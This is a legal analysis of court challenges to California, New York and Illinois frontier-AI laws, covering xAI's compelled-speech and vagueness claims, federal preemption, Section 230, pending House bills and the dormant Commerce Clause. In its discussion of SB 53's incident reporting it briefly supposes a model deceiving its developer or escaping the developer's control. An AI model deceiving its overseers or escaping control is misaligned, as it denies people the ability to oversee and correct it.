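xAI had not identified a particular trade secret, so Bernal did not need to decide whether AB 2013 amounts to a taking. In its complaint, xAI conceded that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and it never alleged that its own were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of "generalizations and hypotheticals". He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle.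 xAI may be able to fix the problem, since courts often let companies describe their secrets in sealed filings.

xAI would still have to show that the law requires it to publish those secrets. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that if the attorney general accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's, xAI would have to explain why its own summary must reveal more. The claim would be much stronger if the state demanded a list of named sources and their sizes. A similar claim against SB 53 would be weaker, because that law lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

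### The vagueness claim

A law violates due process if people of ordinary intelligence can't tell what it requires, or if it has so few standards that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. Courts apply this rule more strictly to laws that affect speech, because people who are unsure of the limits may say less than the law allows. Under a disclosure law, the danger is instead that a cautious company may publish more than it has to.

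xAI objected that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point". It also argued that the law is unclear about whether a developer must describe only the data it used for training or everything it used in development. The list of 12 topics is not exhaustive, so a company could cover all of them and still fall short. And nothing in the statute tells xAI whether its summary "must be 100 words or 100 pages".

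Bernal was not persuaded, at least on the early record. xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty, and the Ninth Circuit has held that a list of criteria can give fair warning without being complete. He thought systems that a developer licenses from someone else might raise a real question, but xAI had not alleged that it runs any such systems.

xAI's strongest objection is about how long the required summary must be. But the term "high-level" suggests that a short summary is enough, and a company that relies on that reading faces little risk until the attorney general asks for more. California could remove most of the doubt by publishing a sample summary.

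SB 53 would probably survive a vagueness challenge too. It defines catastrophic risk by numbers of casualties and dollars of damage, and it lets developers set their own capability thresholds. Its definition of a critical safety incident is more open to challenge. A developer that catches a model deceiving it must decide whether the deception "materially" raises catastrophic risk, and a wrong answer could cost a large developer $1 million. But securities law has long penalized companies based on what is "material", so a judge is unlikely to find the word too vague by itself.

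### The arguments on appeal

xAI still wants strict scrutiny. In its Supreme Court brief, which attacks the Oregon decision that Bernal followed, xAI argued that commercial speech means only speech that proposes a transaction. A law that makes a silent company talk does not regulate commercial speech, on this view, because there was no speech to regulate. The company also warned that the Ninth Circuit's approach has no limit. Shoppers would like to know how Hermès decides who may buy a Birkin handbag, and some customers might care how many hours junior bankers work at Goldman Sachs. If a state may compel any information that a consumer might find useful, it could compel all of this.

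Judge Danielle Forrest raised the same concern at the November argument, asking California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The state can reasonably answer that AB 2013 concerns what went into a product people use, like a list of ingredients, whereas a banker's working hours are not part of the product. The Ninth Circuit's climate ruling, issued nine days before the argument, supports such a limit because it blocked the reporting of suppliers' and customers' emissions.

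California describes the summaries as factual product information. It claims "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as quoted in Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, and argues that information about training data helps people see where a system's biases and limitations might come from. That is a sensible reason for the law, but it gives xAI some support for its claim that the state cares about what models say.

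Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST, 2026), a nonprofit, answered this point in a brief it filed with 28 scholars and civil society groups. It explained that bias in AI development usually means unrepresentative data. A traffic model trained only on weekday data will be wrong about weekends, and a medical model trained on older patients may miss disease in younger ones. LASST also gave examples of buyers who need to know about training data, such as financial advisers with duties to their clients and companies worried about copyright lawsuits. Some of these buyers would need more detail than a high-level summary provides.

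LASST mainly asks the court to apply *Zauderer*. It argues that the summaries are factual, and that xAI writes them in its own words and may add any explanation it likes. Berkeley's phone shops, by contrast, had to display a notice that the city had written. xAI complained that it has no economic motive to publish the summaries, and LASST replied that tobacco companies have none to publish health warnings. This reply is convincing because companies already have a reason to publish whatever helps sales, so disclosure laws matter mainly for information they would rather withhold.

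The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, also sided with California, although it often sues governments over restrictions on speech. The institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarizes its argument that courts should use a relaxed test for laws that give people accurate information about commercial products.

xAI has allies in the related fight over Oregon's law. Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that favors limited government, praised the company's brief and called disclosure "the feckless legislator's favorite tool". Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, also reported that on June 22 the Supreme Court asked the federal government whether it should take the Oregon case. He cited an estimate that the Court eventually hears 70 to 75 percent of the cases in which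 it makes such a request.

If the Supreme Court took the case and narrowed the definition of commercial speech, Bernal's ruling would lose its main legal basis, whatever the Ninth Circuit had decided by then. LASST argues that the circuit's older rulings on phone radiation and sugary drinks would still justify the same result, but that would be true only if the Supreme Court left those rulings in place.

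Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group on California's side, told Transformer that xAI's chances were "probably pretty low" but that a loss for California would close off "a whole avenue of public transparency". The panel could affirm Bernal's ruling on the ground that the record is too thin, without deciding the larger questions.

### What each outcome would mean for SB 53

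The test the panel chooses for AB 2013 would not automatically apply to SB 53. Bernal treated the training data summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose a product. SB 53 is meant to protect the public, including people who never use AI, and part of it concerns models that no customer can use yet. A court could therefore accept his reasoning and still find some of SB 53's disclosures noncommercial. California would answer that businesses want to know whether the models they buy are safe. It could also cite the climate ruling, which treated information for investors as commercial.

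The table predicts how four of SB 53's duties would fare under each test.

| Duty | Facts or judgments | *Zauderer* | *Central Hudson* | Strict scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Facts about company policy, which rest on judgments about danger | Likely survives | Probably survives | Probably fails |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | Test results are facts; conclusions about risk are judgments | Results survive; conclusions uncertain | Uncertain | Likely fails |
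| Report incidents to the state | Mostly facts | Survives | Likely survives | Could survive |
| Follow the company's own framework | Neither, because it regulates conduct | Mostly unaffected | Mostly unaffected | Mostly unaffected |

A published framework describes what a company has decided to do, such as adding certain safeguards before it releases a model that passes a particular hacking test. That is a fact about the company, and the state does not choose the test or the safeguards. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit left open the possibility of laws that require companies to report their existing policies. But SB 53 also requires a large developer without a policy to write one on topics that the legislature selected. A challenger would compare this to California's climate risk law, which the Ninth Circuit blocked partly because it made companies say how a disputed danger should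 affect their plans.

Under *Central Hudson*, California could point out that leading developers published frameworks before any law required it, which suggests that the burden is modest. Under strict scrutiny, the challenger could use the same fact to argue that voluntary publication was already working. The requirement that a large developer publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing its framework is legally riskier than the rest of the framework duty, because it resembles the price explanations that split the Ninth Circuit panel in the Oregon case.

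The summaries of risk assessments are the most vulnerable of SB 53's disclosures because they can include a company's judgments, such as that its model does not significantly raise the risk of a biological attack, as well as facts, such as that the model scored 60 percent on a virology test. California could argue that a company's conclusion is also a fact about the company, but that reasoning would turn every compelled opinion into a fact. The trial judge in *X Corp.* accepted a version of this argument, and the Ninth Circuit reversed him.

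A challenger would also cite *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the ruling on reports about children's exposure to harmful content. California can distinguish that case because SB 53 deals with mass casualties, not offensive or upsetting speech. The distinction works well for a model that attacks a power grid by itself, but less well for biological weapons, because the danger there comes partly from what a model explains to people.

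Under *Central Hudson*, California would need evidence that publishing the summaries makes people safer, for instance because outside researchers find mistakes in a company's tests. Under strict scrutiny, SB 53 itself would create a problem for the state because it already requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. A judge could ask why the state can't collect the other risk assessments the same way, without making companies publish anything.

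Requiring incident reports is easier to defend. A developer gives the date, describes what happened and explains why the event qualifies, and only that explanation calls for much judgment. The reports also go to the state in confidence, so a decision about AB 2013, which requires publication, would not settle how courts should treat them. Even if a court applied strict scrutiny, as in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, California would have a good argument that it has no other quick way to learn that a company has lost control of a model.

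The duty to follow a framework mostly regulates what a company does, so a ruling on compelled speech should not affect it directly unless the state tries to penalize a model's answers. If a court struck down the duty to publish, it could leave in place SB 53's separate requirements that large developers write, implement and comply with a framework. But the duty to comply could lose much of its practical force, because outsiders could no longer compare a company's promises with its behavior, and the attorney general would have to rely on employees or subpoenas to learn what the company had promised.

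## Federal preemption of state AI laws

A company can also argue that federal law displaces a state's AI law, even if the state law violates no one's rights. This argument relies on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which valid federal statutes and treaties override conflicting state laws. If a company won this argument against SB 53, California could not enforce the law, but Congress could still impose the same duties nationwide.

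For now, the preemption argument against the three frontier laws is weak because Congress has not passed a statute on frontier AI safety. President Donald Trump has told federal agencies to look for other ways to override state AI laws, and members of Congress have written bills that would give challengers a much stronger case.

### Three types of preemption

Express preemption occurs when Congress explicitly bars states, by statute, from regulating something. For example, a federal statute that barred states from requiring audits of AI developers would end Illinois's annual audit requirement. The parties would argue mainly about what the statute's words cover. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Supreme Court held that judges should give such a clause its plain meaning, without presuming that Congress wanted to spare state law.

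Field preemption occurs when Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that states may not add even compatible rules. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the federal government occupies the field of nuclear safety, but the Court let California stop new reactors for economic reasons. If Congress put one federal office in charge of licensing frontier models, as it did with reactors, a state probably could not require its own safety license.

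Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law. For example, a federal agency might order a developer to keep a newly discovered hacking capability secret while a state required it to publish the test results. It also applies when a state law obstructs what Congress or a federal agency was trying to achieve. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among airbags and other restraints, so the Supreme Court blocked a state lawsuit that would have penalized Honda for not choosing airbags. If a federal rule gave AI developers a similar choice between outside audits and internal reviews, a court could block Illinois's audit requirement for the same reason.

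A federal decision not to regulate something usually does not preempt state law. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court let a state lawsuit over a boat's unguarded propeller proceed even though the Coast Guard had decided not to require guards. Voluntary federal programs add little support for a preemption claim. In June 2026, Trump set up a voluntary program for developers to share models with the government before release. A company can take part and still publish everything SB 53 requires. SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident reporting rule, which reduces the risk of a conflict if such a rule is adopted.

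### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. The order calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and for action against the "most onerous and excessive" state laws until Congress sets that standard.

The order could not override those laws by itself. A president's order has legal force only when the Constitution or a statute gives the president power to issue it, and no statute lets the president cancel state AI laws. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court applied this principle to President George W. Bush's directive that state courts follow an international court's judgment about foreign prisoners. The Court held that the directive did not bind Texas because neither Congress nor the treaties involved had given Bush the power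 to issue it. As BakerHostetler's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* advised companies, state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court invalidates them or Congress preempts them.

Trump instead gave four agencies tasks that might lead to preemption or discourage states from regulating. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom reviewed their progress in a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation on June 22, 2026. Only the Justice Department had met its deadline.

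| Agency | Task | Deadline | Progress by June 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Created on January 9 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of onerous state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Not published |
| Commerce Department | Announce that states with such laws cannot get certain federal broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Not announced |
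| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list | Waiting for the list |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs | March 11, 2026 | Not issued, though in April the FTC had promised it "very soon" |

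The Justice Department's task force can argue that existing federal regulations preempt a state law, that the law interferes with interstate commerce, or that it is unlawful for some other reason. In April the department joined xAI's suit against Colorado. Jung thought the department would have more difficulty in cases it had to bring alone, and noted that each lawsuit can challenge only one law.

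Frontier AI laws are obvious candidates for the Commerce Department's list because Trump told the department to include laws that may compel AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Being listed would not invalidate a law. Losing broadband money would put pressure on a state but would not preempt its law, since the state could refuse the money and keep the law.

### Whether an agency could preempt state AI laws by itself

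The FCC's task poses the most direct threat to the frontier laws, because a national disclosure standard would cover much of the same ground as SB 53. The argument that it could displace SB 53 has four premises:

1. A federal regulation can preempt state law just as a statute can, if the agency acts within the authority that Congress gave it.
2. Congress gave the FCC authority to decide what AI developers must disclose.
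3. The FCC uses that authority to adopt a binding standard.
4. SB 53 conflicts with the standard.

The argument's first premise is settled law, but the second, which the argument needs, is probably false. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the FCC tried to make states follow its accounting methods for telephone equipment when they set rates for local calls. It argued that the states' own methods would frustrate its policy of encouraging competition. The Supreme Court ruled for the states because Congress had denied the FCC power over local service, and the importance of the FCC's policy did not change that. The Court wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act", let alone preempt state law, until Congress confers that power.

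Two appeals courts have since applied this principle to the internet. In 2018 the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites, and California passed its own. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the Ninth Circuit rejected industry groups' argument that California's law conflicted with the federal policy of leaving providers alone. The FCC had repealed its rules by classifying broadband as an "information service", a category over which it has little regulatory power. The court reasoned that this left the FCC without the power to impose net neutrality rules or to stop California from imposing them.

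The Second Circuit reached the same result in *New York State Telecommunications Association v. James* (2024). New York had required internet providers to offer low-income households service for as little as $15 a month. The court held that the FCC could not bar states from regulating broadband prices when it lacked authority to regulate those prices itself. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

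*ACA Connects* and *James* bind the federal trial judges who would hear challenges to SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The FCC could try to distinguish them by claiming authority over AI models instead of disclaiming it, but it would still have to find that authority in a statute. The Communications Act, which created the FCC, covers communication by wire and radio. Training a model in a data center is not communication by wire or radio, and offering one over the internet does not make a developer a phone company. One section of the act lets the FCC preempt state laws that effectively prohibit telecommunications service, but a duty to publish a safety framework does not stop anyone from offering phone service.

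The FTC has broader authority, since its ban on unfair and deceptive practices covers most businesses, including AI companies. But Trump asked it for a policy statement, in which an agency explains its views without creating binding law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Food and Drug Administration had stated that its drug labeling rules overrode state lawsuits, but the Supreme Court refused to find preemption on that basis. The agency had not given states a chance to comment on that position, and Congress had not authorized it to preempt state law directly.

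An FTC statement could still give a challenger a useful argument if a state forced a company to deceive its customers. Suppose a state required a chatbot to give false crime statistics while the company advertised its answers as accurate. A court could find that the requirement conflicts with the federal ban on deception, even without an FTC statement. None of the three frontier laws resembles this example, because they don't require a model to change its answers.

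### Section 230 and AB 2655

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 has already preempted a state AI law. It prohibits courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, and it bars liability under any state law inconsistent with that rule.

California's AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label certain deceptive, digitally altered content about elections, and it let candidates and officials sue platforms that didn't. The social media company X Corp. and the video site Rumble challenged the law alongside Christopher Kohls, the maker of the Kamala Harris parody. In August 2025, Judge John Mendez ruled in *Kohls v. Bonta* that Section 230 preempted AB 2655 because the law would have made platforms liable for what their users posted. He did not need to decide whether it also violated the First Amendment.

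A developer would have much more trouble using Section 230 to protect its own model's answers. The statute protects a service only from liability for information provided by someone else, and it defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company that trains a model to compose new sentences seems to fit that definition. At a 2023 Supreme Court oral argument about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect material an AI system generates.

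The developer could reply that its users write the prompts and other people wrote the training data, so the model is only a tool for handling their information. That argument is plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, but not when it generates a false accusation that appears in none of its sources.

The Section 230 argument also conflicts with the free speech claims that developers want to make. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that if a platform's recommendations are its own expression, Section 230 does not protect them as someone else's information. In the Minnesota case, xAI argues that users create Grok's images. That position might help the company under Section 230, but it weakens its claim that the images are its own speech.

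Section 230 would be almost no help in a challenge to SB 53, which requires developers to publish documents about their own policies and tests. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), the Ninth Circuit let a city stop rental websites from processing bookings for unlicensed homes because the rule governed the websites' own transactions and did not require them to monitor users' listings.

### The bills in Congress

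A new federal statute could make preemption the strongest ground for challenging the frontier laws. Congress considered a broad preemption measure in 2025, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it from a budget bill.

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a narrower proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have stopped states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", according to MLex's *US Reps. Obernolte, Trahan unveil framework to preempt state AI development laws* (2026). The ban would have lasted three years. In exchange, large developers would have faced federal duties modeled on the state laws, along with audits by federally licensed firms.

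The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft says the ban covers laws "specifically targeting" model development. That wording suggests that a legislature's aim matters, whereas "regulating" could also cover a law that controls development in practice. A court would apply the statute's own words and might give the summary little weight.

Commentators disagreed about how far the ban reached. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum expected the ban to affect the three frontier laws most, but warned that many state laws don't neatly separate development from deployment. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, predicted that the ban would almost certainly preempt other laws too, including California's AB 2013 and parts of a Texas law against building AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He considered the draft's federal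 safety rules the best yet proposed but thought the preemption clause made the whole bill harmful.

On July 23 the sponsors introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, based on the draft's safety provisions (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It limits preemption to three subjects: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. The preemption has no expiry date. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the Act's targets.

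Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would preempt state laws that conflict with its own provisions. A bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal AI testing office, responsible for developing voluntary best practices. Jung argues that this would let federal agencies occupy the whole field of AI regulation and so preempt state laws by implication. This seems unlikely, since a company can follow voluntary advice and still obey a state law.

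Anthropic, which had endorsed Illinois's law, confidentially circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft on October 16, 2026. The draft would have overridden some state laws, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that Anthropic called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Earlier in the year, the company had argued that courts should read preemption narrowly and resolve any ambiguity in favor of the states. It could have held that view sincerely and still drafted too broad a clause, because a few words can decide whether a state law is preempted.

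Congress had enacted none of these proposals as of early December 2026. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17.

### Reading SB 53 against the House bills

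Suppose Congress had enacted the June draft and a large developer sued to stop California from enforcing SB 53. The draft defined development as what a developer does with a model "prior to its deployment", including training it and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds for release. It preserved laws of general applicability and laws governing "post-deployment activities", which included distributing, offering and using AI systems.

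California could not easily rely on the exception for laws of general applicability to defend SB 53. Bullock notes that experts disagree about what such phrases mean in AI bills, but the most basic meaning is a law that does not single out AI, and SB 53 applies only to developers of frontier AI models. The exception would still let the state use its ordinary consumer protection law against a developer that lied about safety.

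The state has a stronger argument about the word "regulating". SB 53 neither tells developers how to train a model nor sets thresholds for release. California could say that most of the law regulates what companies publish about development, not development itself. The developer would answer that SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework as well as publish it, and that the framework must explain how the company assesses a model before release, which the draft defines as part of development.

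The developer would probably win that argument, at least on the duty to follow the framework. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), federal law barred states from adding to its rules on slaughterhouse operations. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs too sick or injured to walk, and the Supreme Court held that the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses treated those pigs. Bullock expects courts applying the June draft to look past a law's label in the same way. But the state would have a better case for the publication duties than it had for the meat ban, because a company can make the required disclosures without changing its models.

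The timing of each duty would also matter. SB 53 requires a company to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a model. California could call this a rule about offering a product, the kind of rule the draft protected. That argument is stronger for release dates and supported languages than for summaries of tests the company ran months earlier.

A similar problem would arise when a company uses a model internally without releasing it. SB 53 requires developers to report on the risks of such use. If "deployment" means giving outsiders access, as it does in the FRONTIER Act, a model in daily internal use would still be in development, and the developer could argue that the draft preempted the reporting duty. A duty to report that a released model had escaped its developer's control would be much less likely to be preempted.

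The table compares the likely results under the June draft and the FRONTIER Act.

| SB 53 duty | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Probably falls | Probably falls |
| Follow the framework | Probably falls | Uncertain |
| Publish a transparency report | Risk summaries probably fall; basic product facts may survive | Risk summaries probably fall; basic product facts may survive |
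| Report incidents to the state | Uncertain, especially for unreleased models | Probably falls |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Probably survives | Probably survives |

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would settle some of these disputes because it names disclosures and incident reports directly. But it would create another over the word "new". California could argue that SB 53 imposes no new obligations because it took effect before Congress acted. The developer would reply that "new" means additional to the federal duties, and that the bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such laws. A ban on enforcement, it would argue, makes little sense if the bill spares every law already in force. The developer's reading is better, and the sponsors' summary supports it. Congress could avoid the lawsuit by deleting "new" or stating that the clause applies to existing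 laws.

The duty to follow a framework is harder to classify under the FRONTIER Act because it is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. A state cap on the computing power used in training would also fall outside those three subjects. The developer would stress that the bill bars obligations "with respect to" them, a broad phrase that could cover compliance with a document that federal law requires developers to publish. The developer could also argue that extra state duties obstruct the federal scheme. In *Geier*, the Supreme Court held that a clause preserving some state laws does not prevent ordinary conflict preemption.

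Preemption under the FRONTIER Act would take effect before some of the federal duties that replace the state ones. Developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish a federal framework and arrange an audit, but the preemption clause has no delayed start. If courts read the clause to cover existing laws, California could lose its power to require published frameworks up to a year before the federal requirement began. Once the federal disclosure rules applied, California's attorney general could enforce them, with penalties of up to $1 million for each day a violation continued.

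## The interstate commerce argument against state AI laws

Even if Congress never passes a preemption bill, a company can argue that the Constitution itself limits what one state may do to a national market. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. From that power the Supreme Court has inferred the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or unduly burden it, even when Congress has not acted. Critics of state AI laws apply the rule in four steps:

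1. A company trains a frontier model once and sells the same model in every state.
2. One state's rule about how the company tests, documents or releases that model therefore governs its conduct in all fifty.
3. If every state wrote its own rule, the combined cost to national commerce would far exceed the benefit to any one state's residents.
4. The dormant Commerce Clause forbids a state to control business elsewhere in this way, or to burden interstate commerce so heavily for so little local gain.

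The first premise is broadly true. Companies vary some features by location, but none trains a separate frontier model for a single state. The second premise holds for rules about training and testing, but much less for rules about how a chatbot must treat users in one state. The last step of the argument is the weakest, because the Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in 2023.

### Discrimination, out-of-state control and balancing

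A law that favors a state's own businesses almost always fails. In *Granholm v. Heald* (2005), the Supreme Court struck down Michigan and New York rules that let local wineries ship wine directly to customers but prohibited or restricted shipments from out-of-state wineries. In Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025), Jed Stiglitz, who directs Cornell's Center for Law and AI, called discrimination between states the core of the doctrine. SB 53 does not discriminate in this way. It imposes the same duties wherever a developer has its headquarters, and much of the burden falls on California's own companies because several of the largest developers are there.

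The Court has also struck down laws that control business outside the state. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), it struck down a Connecticut law that required beer suppliers to promise that their prices there were no higher than in neighboring states. The Court told judges to consider what would happen if many or all states passed similar laws. The fifty-state premise in the AI argument comes from that instruction.

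When a law treats everyone alike and affects interstate commerce only incidentally, courts apply the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). The law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits." In *Pike*, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state so that Arizona would get credit for good fruit. The company already packed them just across the border in California, and a second plant would have cost about $200,000. The Supreme Court found Arizona's interest too slight to justify that expense.

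### What the Supreme Court decided about pork

California voters banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruelly small pens, or from the offspring of such pigs. California imports almost all of its pork, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. Two farm groups sued but conceded that the law did not discriminate against out-of-state producers. They lost in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

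All nine justices rejected the groups' claim that a law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce in other states. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that *Healy* and similar cases were about protectionism, and that virtually every state law has effects beyond the state's borders. But he distinguished these laws from one that directly regulates out-of-state transactions between people with no connection to the state, so a challenger can still object to a law of that kind.

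The justices split over *Pike* in a way that is easy to misreport.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Can courts weigh the producers' costs against the law's moral and health benefits? | Roberts, Alito, Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Thomas, Gorsuch, Barrett |
| Did the producers plausibly allege a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Barrett, Jackson | Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch |
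| Should the *Pike* claim go back to the lower court? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett |

The farm groups lost even though six justices thought courts could balance a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, and five found a substantial burden plausible. Justice Amy Coney Barrett was one of the five, but she thought judges could not compare farmers' costs with Californians' objections to cruelty. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan accepted that kind of balancing but did not see a substantial burden.

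On those votes, a company challenging an AI law would need one more justice than the farm groups had. It might persuade Sotomayor or Kagan with better evidence of a burden. It might also persuade Barrett that the law's burdens and benefits can be compared, which could be easier for AI than for pork because the damage from a cyberattack and the cost of compliance can both be measured in dollars.

### How courts have applied the doctrine since

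California's climate disclosure laws closely parallel SB 53 because they require a company that does business in the state to report on its operations everywhere. Business groups challenged them on both commerce and First Amendment grounds. In February 2025, trial judge Otis Wright dismissed the commerce claim because the groups had not plausibly alleged discrimination or a significant burden on interstate commerce. The groups later had much more success with their free speech claims.

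Challengers have won when a state law regulated transactions in other states. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit blocked a Minnesota law on drug prices because it controlled what manufacturers charged wholesalers outside Minnesota whenever the drug eventually reached a Minnesota patient. A law that set the price one out-of-state company could charge another for access to an AI model would have the same problem, but a requirement to publish a document does not set the terms of any sale.

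A ruling from Utah gives challengers more hope. Utah requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, and many people in the state avoided the checks with VPNs, services that hide a user's location. The legislature responded with a clause that treated anyone physically in Utah as a Utah visitor, even if they used a VPN. Aylo, which owns Pornhub, argued that no technology can reliably locate someone who is hiding their location. *Age Verification Meets the Limits of Technology* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that Judge David Barlow blocked the clause on September 24, 2026, but left the rest of the age-check law in force. *Utah location verification law for porn sites is blocked* (Fisher, 2026) reports that he blocked it because it unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce.

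Barlow's ruling is preliminary and does not bind courts in California, New York or Illinois. But it suggests that the interstate commerce argument still works when a company can't separate one state's users from everyone else's. A website would have had to check the age of every visitor in the world to be sure of obeying Utah's clause.

Two privacy rulings from 2022, the year before *Ross*, involved companies that used people's photographs for facial recognition. In the litigation over Clearview AI, a federal judge in Chicago refused to dismiss claims under Illinois's biometric privacy law, although the company argued that the law would control its business in other states. In *Vance v. Microsoft*, Illinois residents sued over a set of face images that people working for Microsoft had downloaded outside Illinois. The judge ruled for Microsoft because the Illinois law did not cover conduct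 that happened mostly outside the state. A court can likewise avoid the constitutional question by interpreting a state law as not applying outside the state.

As of early December 2026, no published ruling had decided the interstate commerce question for a state law on AI development or transparency. xAI raised it, among other claims, against Colorado in April, but not against California's training data law. AI Challenge Watch lists only First Amendment theories in xAI's Minnesota suit. Across the three suits, xAI evidently doesn't regard the commerce claim as its strongest argument.

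### The case for the argument and the replies

The fullest version of the argument comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy 2025) tries to distinguish AI developers from pork farmers. It argues that a farmer could stop selling in California, or raise part of the herd to California's standard and pass on the cost, but that a developer has fewer options. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't keep them out of New York, and one that offers its model for free can't raise the price to cover the cost of complying. Nor can a developer publish a statement about its risks in only one state, because the laws require it to describe its practices as a whole.

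Perault and Ramaswamy also doubt the benefits. They argue that safety protocols and audits are paperwork that a malicious company could complete while doing harm, and that this work may divert engineers from more ordinary safety problems. They cite a study of Europe's privacy law that found profits fell by 12 percent at small companies and by less than 5 percent at large ones.

Their account of *Ross* contains one error that favors their side and one that hurts it. They write that the four dissenting justices would have invalidated the pork law, but those justices wanted to send the case back for a lower court to consider the *Pike* claim, as the Federalist Society explains in its summary. They also write that a majority found the burden insufficient, but only four justices did.

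Most of the essay's evidence concerns startups, but the heavier duties in all three frontier laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The essay also predates SB 53's enactment and criticizes an early version of the RAISE Act. Unlike the enacted laws, that version could have stopped a company from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The point about published weights still holds, because the developer can't choose which states the weights end up in.

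The federal government adopted this argument in a December 2025 executive order, in which the president directed the Justice Department's AI task force to challenge state laws on this ground among others. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the attorney general's January memo carrying out that instruction, lists the commerce ground first. The attorney general or a designee chairs the task force, which includes members from the office of the Solicitor General, the government's advocate in the Supreme Court. The memo's only support for the commerce ground is the order's statement that state-by-state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and makes compliance harder, especially for startups.

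That is a reason for Congress to pass a national law, but it doesn't show that any particular state law is unconstitutional. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* makes this objection, arguing that courts judge each statute on specific evidence of the burden it imposes and do not treat variety among states as an injury. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues One Rule Executive Order to Curb State AI Regulation*, states would also question whether the federal government may bring such a suit, since companies have traditionally brought them. The government could cite *In re Debs* (1895), in which the Supreme Court let it seek an injunction against a railroad strike partly to protect interstate commerce.

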